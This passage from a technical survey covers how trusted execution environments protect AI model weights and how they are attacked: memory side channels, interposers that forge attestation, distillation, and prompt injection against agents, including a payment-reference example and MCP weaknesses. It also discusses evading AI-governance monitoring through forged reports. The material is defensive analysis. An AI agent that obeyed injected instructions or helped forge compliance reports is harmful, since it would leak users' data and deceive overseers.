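The simplest defence against SparSEEty is to stop skipping neurons. This loses a speedup of up to two times, but the host then sees the same memory pattern for every prompt. Jo and colleagues also suggest storing the weights in a secret order on an encrypted disk. This slows the server less but is a weaker defence, because the order stays fixed and someone who can send their own prompts could still learn which pages go with which words.

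Protecting the tokenizer takes more work, because it can't work without its table. The usual solution is oblivious RAM, which stores data so that an observer can't tell one lookup from another. Putting the entries in random places isn't enough, because an attacker can find them again with test prompts.

Hornetz and colleagues found that a table of this kind made each lookup 53 to 369 times slower. They considered this acceptable because a lookup still took only microseconds, but a tokenizer does many lookups for every prompt. In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the whole process and found that a standard version made users wait 3.1 times as long, on average, for the first word of an answer.

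| How the tokenizer runs | Time compared with an unprotected tokenizer |
|---|---|
| Standard oblivious RAM, arranged as a tree | 19.3 times |
| Square-root oblivious RAM, including reshuffles | 114.1 times |
| Square-root oblivious RAM, without the reshuffles | 3.6 times |
| On the GPU | 631.7 times |

Square-root oblivious RAM stores the table in a secret random order, along with some dummy entries. After reading an entry, the program keeps a copy in a small list, and it scans the whole list at every lookup. If it needs the same entry again, it uses the copy and reads a dummy from the table, so the observer never sees it read the same place in the table twice. Eventually the program has to reshuffle the whole table, which takes most of the time.

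Because a tokenizer's table never changes, Lee and colleagues could keep several shuffled copies of it and reshuffle the used ones while the GPU worked on an earlier part of the prompt. On a TDX machine with an H100, three of the four models they tested took no longer than usual to start answering prompts of typical length. The main drawback is the extra memory the copies need. This is probably the best defence available for the tokenizer, but it is new and other researchers should test it.

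The host can still see the length of the prompt and the processing time. Lee and colleagues obscure the number of lookups by adding dummy ones up to a fixed multiple, and also suggest grouping prompts by length.

The extra computation that padding requires depends on how much a service wants to hide. If a bank padded every prompt to a multiple of 512 tokens, a 40-token question would look the same as a 500-token one, but the model would have to process nearly 13 times as many tokens for the short question. The bank would have to pad answers separately.

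Song and colleagues propose making the GPU's writes cover the same amount of memory whatever the model is doing. They also suggest giving customers separate memory controllers, the hardware that handles traffic to main memory. Separate controllers would stop another customer from spying, but not a hostile host, because the host decides where each customer's workload runs.

Hiding ciphertext stops a software attacker from using HyperTheft, but it doesn't address page faults. Hornetz and colleagues say vendors could also let a guest forbid the host from blocking its most sensitive pages, but TDX has no such setting. A guest can also monitor for unusual numbers of page faults, but Jo and colleagues designed their attack to cause few of them.

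### Who has to fix it

Vendors mostly leave the defence against side channels to the people who write software for TEEs. According to Hornetz and colleagues, Intel's threat model for TDX excludes this kind of leak, and AMD explicitly excludes a hypervisor that monitors page accesses. The researchers told Intel and several large AI companies about their attack in November 2025. Intel replied in an announcement, also called *TDXRay* (2026), that the attack relies on "architecturally permitted observation" and that software inside the TEE can prevent it by following Intel's guidelines.

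Intel's answer is reasonable for encryption software, whose developers have spent years removing memory patterns that depend on secrets. It is less convincing for language models, because developers wrote the common tokenizers for speed, assuming nobody was watching their memory, and most companies that run models install them as they are. Intel could also do more here, since the host can block pages only because the vendor's design allows it, and Intel has already built a hardware defence against single-stepping.

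For now, the bank has to choose software that hides its lookups and doesn't skip neurons. Its clients can't easily check whether it has, because an attestation report identifies the program but doesn't show how it uses memory.

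## What happens when the adversary has physical access to the machine?

An attacker who can only run software on the host has to find a flaw or watch access patterns. One who can also open the server has an easier way in, because a suitable device can tap the wires that carry data between the processor and its memory. In October 2025, researchers mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used such a device to steal an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server. Intel and AMD don't plan to fix the weakness, because they exclude this kind of attack from the protections they claim for their server TEEs.

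### Tapping the memory bus

The interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory module and the slot it plugs into. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. Their attack was also the first of this kind on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

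The tap is useful only to someone who also controls the host's software. Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels between them, before SGX or TDX will turn on, but the tap could watch only one channel. The researchers worked out which addresses used that channel and changed the operating system so that it put the data they wanted at those addresses. They also kept flushing the processor's cache, because data that stays in the cache never crosses the wires. Finally, they controlled the enclave's progress closely enough to start recording at the right moment.

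### Finding a key without decrypting anything

The researchers targeted a single Intel-signed enclave that both SGX and TDX attestation depend on. The enclave's key certifies the keys that sign attestation reports, and the enclave has to use main memory while running.

To sign something, the enclave picks a secret random number, *k*, and multiplies a public starting value, *P*, by it, using a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work back from the result to *k*. To save time, the enclave first makes a table of small multiples of *P*. It then goes through *k* a few bits at a time and fetches the matching multiple from the table. Anyone can compute the table's contents, but the order in which the enclave fetches them reveals *k*.

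Memory encryption should hide that order, but Intel's server encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. In a toy version that encrypts two bits at a time and writes every value to the same address, each of the four possible values would have its own fixed ciphertext.

| Two bits of *k* | Value from the table | Ciphertext on the wires |
|---|---|---|
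| 00 | 0 × *P* | 7C |
| 01 | 1 × *P* | E1 |
| 10 | 2 × *P* | 3A |
| 11 | 3 × *P* | 95 |

The enclave builds the table in a known order, so the attacker can fill in the last column just by watching. When the enclave then uses the table, the attacker sees 3A, 95 and E1, looks them up, and reads off 10, 11 and 01. The secret number is 101101 in binary, or 45.

One such number is enough to give away the private key. In this type of signature, the public values *r*, *s* and *h* (a hash of the message) satisfy

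*s* × *k* = *h* + *r* × *d* (mod *n*)

where *d* is the private key and "mod *n*" means that only the remainder after dividing by the public number *n* counts. If *n* is 97, *h* is 10, *r* is 3 and *s* is 77, then 77 × 45 leaves a remainder of 70. So 10 + 3*d* = 70, and the private key is 20. Real keys are far longer, but Chuang and colleagues still needed to watch only one signing operation.

The method wouldn't reveal a model's weights directly, but a thief who can get the key that decrypts the weights doesn't need to read them from memory.

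### What the stolen key allows

The server had Intel's best security status, "UpToDate". With its key, the researchers could sign a report for any software, on any computer. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the attack takes about 15 minutes. The researchers also made a report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification at the top level. Raising the minimum firmware version helps a bank against flaws such as Fabricked, but it does not prevent this attack.

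Chuang and colleagues then tried the key on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software in TDX. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed the checks while running a programming notebook and a front end for a language model without any TEE protection.

They didn't have to break the GPU, because a remote customer relies on a program inside the CVM to check the GPU. A forged processor report can carry that program's fingerprint even when the machine is running a different one. The bank would then send its model's key to an ordinary program, possibly on a server with no GPU TEE. So on these processors, NVIDIA doesn't meet its stated goal of protecting against interposers on the main memory bus.

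Better protection for Intel's own signing enclaves wouldn't be enough. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from the enclave of Secret Network, a blockchain meant to keep computation confidential. They used that key to get the master key for the whole network.

The AMD result is narrower but still serious. AMD's newest server processors, the Zen 5 generation, can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from a device on the wires, so Chuang and colleagues could again match ciphertexts. They recovered signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a CVM, even though OpenSSL's signing code is constant-time, meaning that its timing and memory addresses don't depend on the secret.

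They didn't extract AMD's attestation key, which the separate security processor uses, but signing keys like the ones they took also secure web connections. An attacker who steals the connection key while a client is waiting can carry out the relay attack on attested TLS. That theft had seemed unlikely, but there is now a demonstrated way to do it.

### Devices that change what memory returns

*TEE.fail* extended WireTap, which many of the same researchers had disclosed a month earlier. WireTap used the same matching idea against SGX on servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory, and took under 45 minutes. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also works on DDR4 but actively interferes with memory, and it affects both SGX and SEV-SNP. Its developers told The Hacker News (2025) that their $50 interposer passes all the trust checks at start-up and later redirects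 protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

Battering RAM works against updated machines because its interposer behaves normally until the machine has finished checking whether two addresses lead to the same piece of memory. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilk, 2025) describes an earlier attack that cost about $10 and created such duplicates. AMD responded by adding the check, which Intel's server TEEs already had.

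In September 2026, some of the same researchers extended active attacks to DDR5. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, that drops selected writes to memory. The old ciphertext stays in place and still decrypts correctly when the processor reads it. No current server TEE can detect this, because none checks that the data it reads is the latest version written.

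On TDX, the researchers used lost writes to gain control of the tables that decide which memory a guest can reach. They could then turn on debugging in somebody else's CVM, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and read its memory. The victim's attestation status didn't change. Intel's optional cryptographic integrity mode blocks this version of the attack, but it doesn't stop attackers from forging the measurement of a CVM they own. The forgery is just as serious for the bank, which would send its key to the attacker's CVM. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD is more limited.

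DDRop also makes an inside job easier. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and a slower memory bus, which somebody might notice. DDRop's interposer is compact, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. After that single visit, the attacker can do the rest in software.

### Why the vendors won't fix it

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing a paper it published in 2021, which states that the encryption in server SGX gives limited confidentiality, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when an attacker has physical access. Intel therefore didn't assign the attacks CVE numbers. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the DDR5 attack doesn't change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope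 for SEV-SNP. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop.

The vendors have a decent case. They designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator provides physical security and the TEE protects against remote administrators and intruders. Rezabek and colleagues point out that memory encryption still defeats simpler physical attacks, such as chilling memory chips to read their contents later. According to Chuang and colleagues, giving up the older, stronger encryption raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Under the old limit, vendors couldn't have offered a TEE for large language models. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in existing processors.

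The researchers reply that customers don't use the products this way. Chuang and colleagues say that many applications use TEEs explicitly to avoid trusting the operator, while the hardware relies on that operator for physical security. De Meulemeester and colleagues similarly say that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider.

I'd put the difficulty this way: the exclusion is public, but it isn't visible where customers make their decision.

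Intel gives a server with an interposer inside the same top status as one in a guarded building. The customer must also trust the cloud company with the hardware but not with the hypervisor. That makes sense if the customer fears a rogue administrator or an intruder, but much less sense if the customer fears the company itself.

### A large cloud

The exclusion of physical attacks may matter little to a bank that rents from Google, Microsoft or Amazon. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. An outsider can't walk in and fit an interposer, and an insider would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a live system and get the data out without a colleague reporting it.

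De Meulemeester and colleagues list some remaining routes to physical access, including technicians and contractors who can reach the racks, tampering while the hardware is in transit, and access that a government compels. The Ritual engineer takes compelled access especially seriously and notes that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which come with a gag order. This figure is weak evidence, because the letters cover customer records such as billing details and don't authorise anyone to tap a server. But a government could use other legal powers, and the bank might never find out.

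The larger problem is that the cloud's guards protect only the cloud's own machines. Suppose an attacker buys a server of the same type, extracts its attestation key at home, and works with a rogue administrator who has passwords but can't enter the data centre. The administrator redirects the bank's attestation request to a program running outside the trusted execution environment, which returns a report signed with the extracted key. The signature traces back to Intel, so the bank sends the program the key that decrypts its model.

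The bank can prevent this by checking that the report comes from a machine the cloud company controls. When the Ritual engineer compared providers, Microsoft and Amazon signed statements confirming this. Google didn't for TDX or SEV-SNP, but was reportedly working on it. Amazon's statement covers Nitro, its own isolation system, which doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's TEEs do, so the customer has to trust Amazon completely.

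### A proprietary model on the customer's premises

The exclusion matters much more when an AI developer installs a secret model in a customer's building. Under NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture, the platform operator, who runs the servers, is responsible for keeping them available and starting the CVM correctly, but shouldn't get unencrypted weights, model keys or the contents of memory. The design aims to keep these from anyone with privileged access to the infrastructure, including data-centre staff, as long as they use "normal platform control".

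Fitting an interposer goes beyond normal platform control, and the same document excludes physical attack. If the customer runs its own servers, the party that must not see the weights owns the building and controls its security, so it can attempt the attack whenever and as often as it likes. Once it has forged an attestation, it can get the model's key from the developer and decrypt its copy of the weights.

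The hardware is still useful against a customer's careless or dishonest staff, who might otherwise copy an unencrypted file from a disk. It also means that theft requires a deliberate act that would be hard to explain in court. A developer could get more protection by putting the server in a third party's data centre that the customer can't enter, or by sealing the machine and inspecting it regularly. But RAND said in its report on securing weights that TEEs for the most dangerous models must resist physical attack, and current server TEEs don't meet that standard.

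### An open network

Some computing networks, mostly connected with blockchains, let anyone add a server that produces a valid attestation. Users may not know who owns the server or what country it is in. The TEE is supposed to make knowing this unnecessary, so excluding physical attacks from the threat model removes the main reason to trust the network.

The WireTap researchers joined Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. They recommended that such networks stop letting arbitrary operators run trusted nodes. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or started to do so.

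AI services face the same problem if strangers hold their machines. A user who accepts an attestation from an unknown operator, with no other evidence, is taking that operator's word that nobody has opened the server. Chutes, which offers confidential GPU computing, says that asking users to take its word would defeat the purpose of building on TEEs.

Having several operators run the same job improves integrity, because one honest operator can expose a wrong answer. But it weakens confidentiality, because each additional operator who holds a secret might leak it. If 20 operators each had an independent 1% chance of stealing a model, the chance that at least one would steal it is about 18%. The same arithmetic applies to a developer that installs its model at 20 customers' sites.

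### Checking whether an operator follows AI rules

Governments might one day agree to limit which models a data centre may run or how much training it may do. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers whether TEEs could verify compliance with such rules without exposing users' conversations. Each machine would attest that it runs approved software, which applies the required safety filters and logs how much computation the machine uses. An inspector could check the reports without reading any prompts.

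Gloria Z, who wrote the post during a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, includes physical attacks in her threat model because the operator under inspection has the chips. She calls key extraction with an interposer "relatively low-hanging fruit" in a treaty scenario. She also considers secret backdoors and collusion by the vendor realistic threats, because the adversary may be a state with large intelligence services and influence over chip makers.

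In this case, a stolen attestation key undermines the integrity of the operator's reports to the inspector rather than the secrecy of the weights, which the operator may already have. The operator wants to run forbidden work while reporting permitted work, and it doesn't have to do so on a large scale. Gloria Z estimates that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict training threshold in one proposed treaty, in about 100 days.

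She suggests several checks that don't depend on the chip's signature alone. Inspectors could measure electricity use and network traffic, which differ between training and answering prompts. They could rerun a random sample of the declared work. They could also demand a quick calculation that a GPU can finish in time only if the declared model is already in its memory. An operator would have to defeat all of these checks at once, which is much harder than forging a report. A TEE could contribute evidence to such an inspection, but inspectors shouldn't rely on today's hardware alone.

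### What each remedy asks one to trust

Most proposed remedies assume that an attacker with physical access can break a TEE, and are designed to show that the machine is somewhere safe.

| Remedy | Whom one has to trust besides the chip maker | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved processors | Whoever keeps the list, and whoever guards the machines on it | Clouds, and networks willing to restrict entry |
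| TEE Anchor | The organisation that signs for its own machines | The same |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, and a second security chip or its virtual equivalent | Clouds |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | The members who inspect machines and vote on them | Clouds and smaller hosting companies |
| New memory encryption | Nobody else | All four cases, against interposers |

The simplest defence is a list of approved processors. Every chip has a unique identifier, and Intel's certificates tie each attestation key to the chip it came from. A report forged with a key extracted from a server in someone's garage therefore carries that server's identifier, and a bank that accepts only listed chips will reject it. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists.

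The list of approved machines fails if an attacker stole a chip's key before the chip reached the data centre, because the key would then belong to an approved machine. Intel offers a factory reset for SGX that lets a new owner replace the old platform identity. The list also can't show whether anyone has opened a server since it was added.

*TEE Anchor*, published by Ao Sakurai of Acompany in September 2026, replaces the central list with certificates. A cloud company or bank signs a certificate for each of its chips. The customer verifies the normal attestation, then checks that the identifier in the report matches the one in the certificate. In tests on Intel machines, this added about 5 milliseconds. An organisation can withdraw a certificate as soon as it suspects a problem, without waiting for the chip maker.

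Sakurai's design covers Intel, AMD and Arm, although he could test Arm only in emulation because no production hardware existed. Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors, and AMD can issue special signing keys to registered cloud companies. All three schemes depend on the organisation's physical security. Sakurai explicitly excludes an attacker who can reach the organisation's machines, so a certificate signed by a customer would be worthless to a developer that fears that customer.

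In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek and colleagues present a system called Data Center Execution Assurance. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that records how a machine started. The cloud company certifies the TPM or a virtual version of it. The customer then checks that the TPM's record and the CVM's attestation describe the same start-up. This check is meant to stop an attacker from combining a TPM in a real data centre with a TEE somewhere else.

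The argument for trusting the cloud company is economic. It would lose more in reputation and future business by tampering with its own servers than it could gain. That is plausible for a bank's model, but less so for a frontier model that a government wants. The researchers built their prototype on Intel machines at Google, and AMD's processors lack some of the measurements it needs. Sakurai objects that a trusted platform module (TPM) adds weaknesses and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its evidence. The delay hardly matters if the bank checks a server once before sending its key.

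The Proof of Cloud Alliance is a separate project with a similar name. Its members confirm that a particular processor is at a particular provider, then add it to a shared register by majority vote. This spreads trust across several organisations, which is useful when a hosting company can't or won't vouch for its own machines. But the Ritual engineer found that only the first level, where people act as witnesses, was in operation, and that checking every processor this way doesn't scale. Continuous monitoring, which might detect someone opening a server after the visit, was only planned.

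New memory encryption is the only remedy in the table that would help a developer whose customer holds the machine. Encrypting each write differently would stop the matching in *TEE.fail*, but an attacker could still discard or replay writes. To stop DDRop as well, the processor must track which version of each piece of memory is current. Client SGX did both, but it used more memory and slowed the processor more than Intel would accept on servers. De Meulemeester and Wilk say that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned this kind of strong cryptography, and that the main alternative, building memory into the processor's package, limits how much memory the machine can have.

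Even this wouldn't hide which memory addresses an enclave uses. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone tapping the bus can see the addresses, because they aren't encrypted. Software that looks up tokens in a table would therefore still need to hide its access patterns.

Chip makers know how to build hardware that reacts to tampering. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a new line of AMD chips with a layer of sensors on the back. The chip won't start if someone removes this layer. But these are adaptive chips for uses such as defence and industrial systems, not server processors, and AMD won't have samples until the second half of 2027. The sensors protect only the chip itself, so they wouldn't detect an interposer in a memory slot.

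## Which threats to a foundation model remain even if the hardware holds?

Even if a TEE had no bugs or side channels and nobody could defeat it with an interposer, the model inside would still be open to some attacks. Isolation controls who can read or change what is inside the TEE, and many attacks don't require doing either. The table groups the remaining threats by why isolation doesn't stop them.

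| Why isolation doesn't help | Threat | Main defence besides the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker only uses the service | Training a rival model on the answers | Account checks, usage monitoring, altered answers |
| | Drawing out memorised training data | Keeping private records out of training |
| | Prompt injection | Limits on what the model can do |
| The fault is in the trusted software | A bug or a malicious dependency | Less code, audits, prompt updates |
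| | A model provider that misuses prompts | Code that outsiders can read and rebuild |
| The secret is also outside the TEE | A badly guarded key or spare copy of the weights | A key server the host can't control |
| | An agent that sends data to an outside tool | Checks on every tool call |
| The host runs the machine | Refusing service | A second host |
| The chip maker vouches for the TEE | A dishonest or compelled chip maker | Very little |

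### Copying abilities without copying weights

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, keeps the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model has its own weights and can be much smaller. A TEE doesn't prevent this, because only the answers leave it, and the service exists to provide them.

The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a typical case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and produced 10,750 examples in two languages. They used the examples to further train Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

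Recovering the weights themselves from a model's answers is much harder. The best-known attack gets only the last layer, and it needs the numerical scores behind the answers. The last layer multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, by a matrix *W* to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

*z* = *Wh*

Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same *d* columns. Suppose a toy model has four tokens and the attacker collects the scores (1, 1, 3, 4), (2, 1, 5, 5) and (3, 1, 7, 6). The third list is twice the second minus the first. If every further list is also a mixture of the first two, the attacker knows that *d* is 2. The attacker can also recover the columns of *W* from the lists, up to a change of coordinates.

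Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the weights of commercial models this way in 2024, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). But the last layer holds only a small share of a large model's weights, about 6.5% in Llama 3 8B and 0.5% in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A provider can stop the attack by returning only text, or weaken it by disturbing the scores, as *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes.

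A competitor usually wants a model's abilities rather than its weights, and can copy them by training another model on its answers. The cost depends on how many answers the competitor needs, not on how many parameters the model has. A larger model may even be a better target, since it gives better answers to learn from. Chrapek and colleagues dismissed "whole model extraction" in 2024 because it scales poorly to large models. That is still correct if they meant recovering the weights, but it doesn't apply to copying abilities.

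### The distillation dispute

In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data obtained this way.

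Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports billions of tokens taken through millions of requests since late 2024. Anthropic separately accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which isn't obviously more than a legitimate heavy user would have.

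These accusations come from one side of a trade dispute. China's foreign ministry called them unfounded, and Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

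Even on the more modest view, developers find distillation useful enough to do it at scale, so the 2024 paper was wrong to set query-based copying aside. Weight theft still matters, because someone who steals the weights has the whole model, while Reuters reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

A TEE does help a little here, because it stops a hostile host from collecting every customer's questions and answers as free training data. The host has to open an account and pay for its own queries like anyone else.

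In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten other defences against six ways of copying a model from its text answers, and found that how well a defence worked depended on the attack. In the tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from a 70-billion-parameter one, usually with 1,000 queries. Some defences look for suspicious queries, some alter the answers so that they teach less, and others leave a trace that the owner can later detect in the copy. An attacker could weaken the trace by paraphrasing the answers before training on them, but this could also make the copy worse.

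The bank faces less risk of having its model copied than a public service does, because it knows who its clients are and can cap how many questions each of them asks. But a model with one narrow job can probably be copied from fewer answers than a general one.

### Memorised data and prompt injection

A model can repeat passages from its training data. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) defines data extraction as occurring when some prompt makes the model produce text from a protected set, either exactly or closely enough. If the bank fine-tuned its model on clients' statements, one client might type the beginning of another client's statement and get the rest. The TEE would not prevent this, because it would encrypt the reply and send it to the client who typed the prompt.

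The best defence is to keep such records out of the training data. The bank can store them separately and give the model only the statements of the client who is asking. Chrapek and colleagues describe how to run this kind of store in a second TEE, using the same attestation flow. If the bank has to train on private records, it can use differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one record affects the model.

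In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model will read. For example, anyone who sends a client money can write a payment reference that instructs the model to leave certain payments out of its summary. Zhou and colleagues explain that current models have nowhere to enforce a boundary between the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside documents, because all three arrive as tokens in one sequence. The hardware can't supply that boundary either, because it protects the tokens without distinguishing those the model should obey from the rest.

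Malicious instructions in a model's input can cause worse harm than a bad summary. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. Nobody can yet filter out all such instructions, so a developer should limit what the model can access in case it follows one.

### Bugs in the trusted software

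Even a perfect TEE does not fix flaws in the program it runs. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* excludes application vulnerabilities from the scope of its design.

The program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) has to read a lot of data that the host can influence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a hostile host could pose as a server and send malformed replies to the software in the TEE that looks up network addresses or fetches keys. If that software mishandles a reply, the attacker may be able to run code inside the TEE, where the weights are unencrypted. Libraries such as PyTorch and their dependencies also bring in bugs, and somebody may have tampered with them before they were installed.

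The same applies to the tools that build the program. At a security conference in 2016, researchers showed that SGX build tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. A program built with the replaced tools would have had a valid measurement, and the bank would have approved it.

Poisoned weights are even harder to notice. Forough and colleagues point out that if someone corrupts a public model before the bank downloads and fine-tunes it, the model will pass attestation and run as the attacker intended.

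After a bug is fixed, a hostile host can still start the vulnerable version of the program and ask for the model's key, because the old version's measurement remains valid. The bank's key server has to stop accepting that measurement as soon as the new version is running.

### A small library operating system or a full virtual machine?

Putting less code in the TEE can reduce the number of bugs there. Gramine, the thin layer that Chrapek and colleagues used with SGX, removes some attack routes that a CVM's full guest operating system leaves open. A full guest needs drivers for its virtual disk and network card, and the host controls what those devices send. Gramine needs no such drivers, although it still has to request files and connections from the host and check what comes back. Neither Gramine nor a CVM helps with a bug in PyTorch or the serving program, because that code runs inside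 the TEE in both cases.

Chrapek and colleagues conclude that SGX gives stronger security for smaller models and that a confidential virtual machine (CVM) is easier to use. That seems right for a model that runs on a CPU. But NVIDIA's GPU TEE needs a CVM, so a bank whose larger model needs a GPU can't really choose SGX.

NVIDIA's design uses a minimal guest system with no ordinary Linux distribution, a cut-down set of files and its own small start-up program. This leaves an attacker fewer services to exploit, though the guest still includes the Linux kernel. The design is probably the best compromise available for a model that runs on a GPU.

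### A design for three parties that don't trust each other

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 paper sets out design principles for a service in which the model's owner, its users and the company that runs the machines distrust one another.

| Party | What it wants to hide | What it needs to know about the program in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights and architecture | That it doesn't copy them out |
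| User | Prompts and answers | That it doesn't store, log or forward them |
| Service provider | Nothing of its own | That it can show the other two it has no access |

The loader that runs the model inside the TEE has to read every party's secrets, so the main requirement is that it use them only to produce answers. Its only connection to the outside is one fixed channel to the host.

The service provider can decrypt prompts when they arrive and then pass them to the TEE, which protects the weights but lets the provider read every prompt. Alternatively, the user's software can encrypt prompts so that only the TEE can read them.

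With NVIDIA's current GPUs, the CVM handles the unencrypted data too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement in which only the GPU holds the key and the processor just passes ciphertext along, so nobody would have to trust the processor's software.

All three parties need to inspect the loader's source code and confirm that the finished program matches it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the program with its source if the parties can't compile the source into identical bytes. This inspection is the paper's defence against a model provider that misuses prompts. It works only if the provider agrees to show its code, and users can't force it to.

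The choice of key server matters as much as the TEE. The most convenient option is the cloud company's own key service, with a rule that releases the key only to the approved program. But the cloud company, or someone who takes over the bank's administrator account, could change the rule, request the key and decrypt the stored weights without involving the TEE.

The bank can avoid this by running a key server on its own machine, if it has the skill to secure the server and check attestation reports correctly. It can also generate the key inside the TEE and keep it there. RAND's report requires this second option for the models whose theft would be most dangerous, but it is awkward because many TEEs have no permanent private storage. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when the model is being loaded.

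Encrypting the copy in the TEE does not protect other copies. Unless the developer trained the model inside a TEE, unencrypted weights existed somewhere before deployment, and backups may still exist. The paper recommends destroying such copies or training the model in a TEE as well.

The design deals well with a dishonest host and fairly well with a dishonest model provider, but it does much less about users. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the system needs defences against people who try to extract the model, but they don't include distillation among the risks they analyse.

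### Agents that use outside tools

An agent is a language model that plans several steps, calls tools such as databases or payment systems, and keeps a record of its actions. Suppose the bank lets its model check and pay a client's bill. The TEE can protect the model, the client's data and the agent's passwords, but once the agent sends the client's details to the billing company's server, their safety depends on that company's security.

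Forough and colleagues note that attestation can show which program a tool is running, but not that its answers are true or harmless. A tool that passes attestation can still return a document containing a hidden instruction, which the agent may follow using the bank's passwords.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Forough and colleagues describe an analysis that found three weaknesses in it:

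- A tool server can claim any permissions it likes.
- A server can insert messages that look as if they came from the user.
- Replies from different servers mix in the model's context with no record of who sent what.

Across 847 attack scenarios, prompt injections succeeded 23–41% more often with MCP than with comparable connections without it. The same work proposes AttestMCP, an extension that authenticates messages and checks what each server is allowed to do. This would stop an impostor, but a genuine server could still send harmful text.

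Omega, a system that runs agents on AMD SEV-SNP and an H100, comes closer to solving the problem by checking each tool call against a written policy before allowing it. If the policy allowed payments only to payees the client had approved, a deceived agent couldn't pay anyone else. It could still pay an approved company the wrong amount unless the policy also covered amounts.

Agents also depend on memory that lasts from one session to the next. A host that can't read this memory may still be able to replace it with an old copy, which might lack the record of a bill the agent has already paid. Preventing this takes a counter or log that the host can't reset to an earlier state, which ordinary attestation doesn't provide. The host may also see which tools the agent calls and when. A call to a debt adviser's server, for example, suggests that a client has debt problems even if the message is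 encrypted.

If the agent passes work to other agents, the client would need to know that each one runs in a sound TEE and that the final action matches the original request. Forough and colleagues found no complete method for verifying the TEEs. Verifying the action is harder because the request exists only as ordinary language, which any agent along the way can misread or change.

### Refusing service, and trusting the chip maker

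The host can always stop the model, and a TEE gives it extra ways to do so. For example, the host can delay the attestation service so that the model starts but never receives its key. The bank's only real remedy is a second host, which is another place from which someone might steal the model. An offline key server also slows recovery, because somebody has to reconnect it before the model can restart.

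A dishonest chip maker is a more fundamental problem, because every check in the system ultimately relies on its signature. The maker could sign a report for an ordinary program or ship firmware that leaks memory. A government might order it to do either, and a thief with the root key could forge reports without the maker's knowledge. A list of approved processors wouldn't help, since anyone with the root key can put an approved identifier in a false report.

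Using chips from two makers doesn't solve this either. In a system with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, both chips handle unencrypted weights, so either company could betray the bank. The cryptographic alternatives remove the need to trust a chip maker, but none can yet hide both a large model and its prompts at a useful speed.

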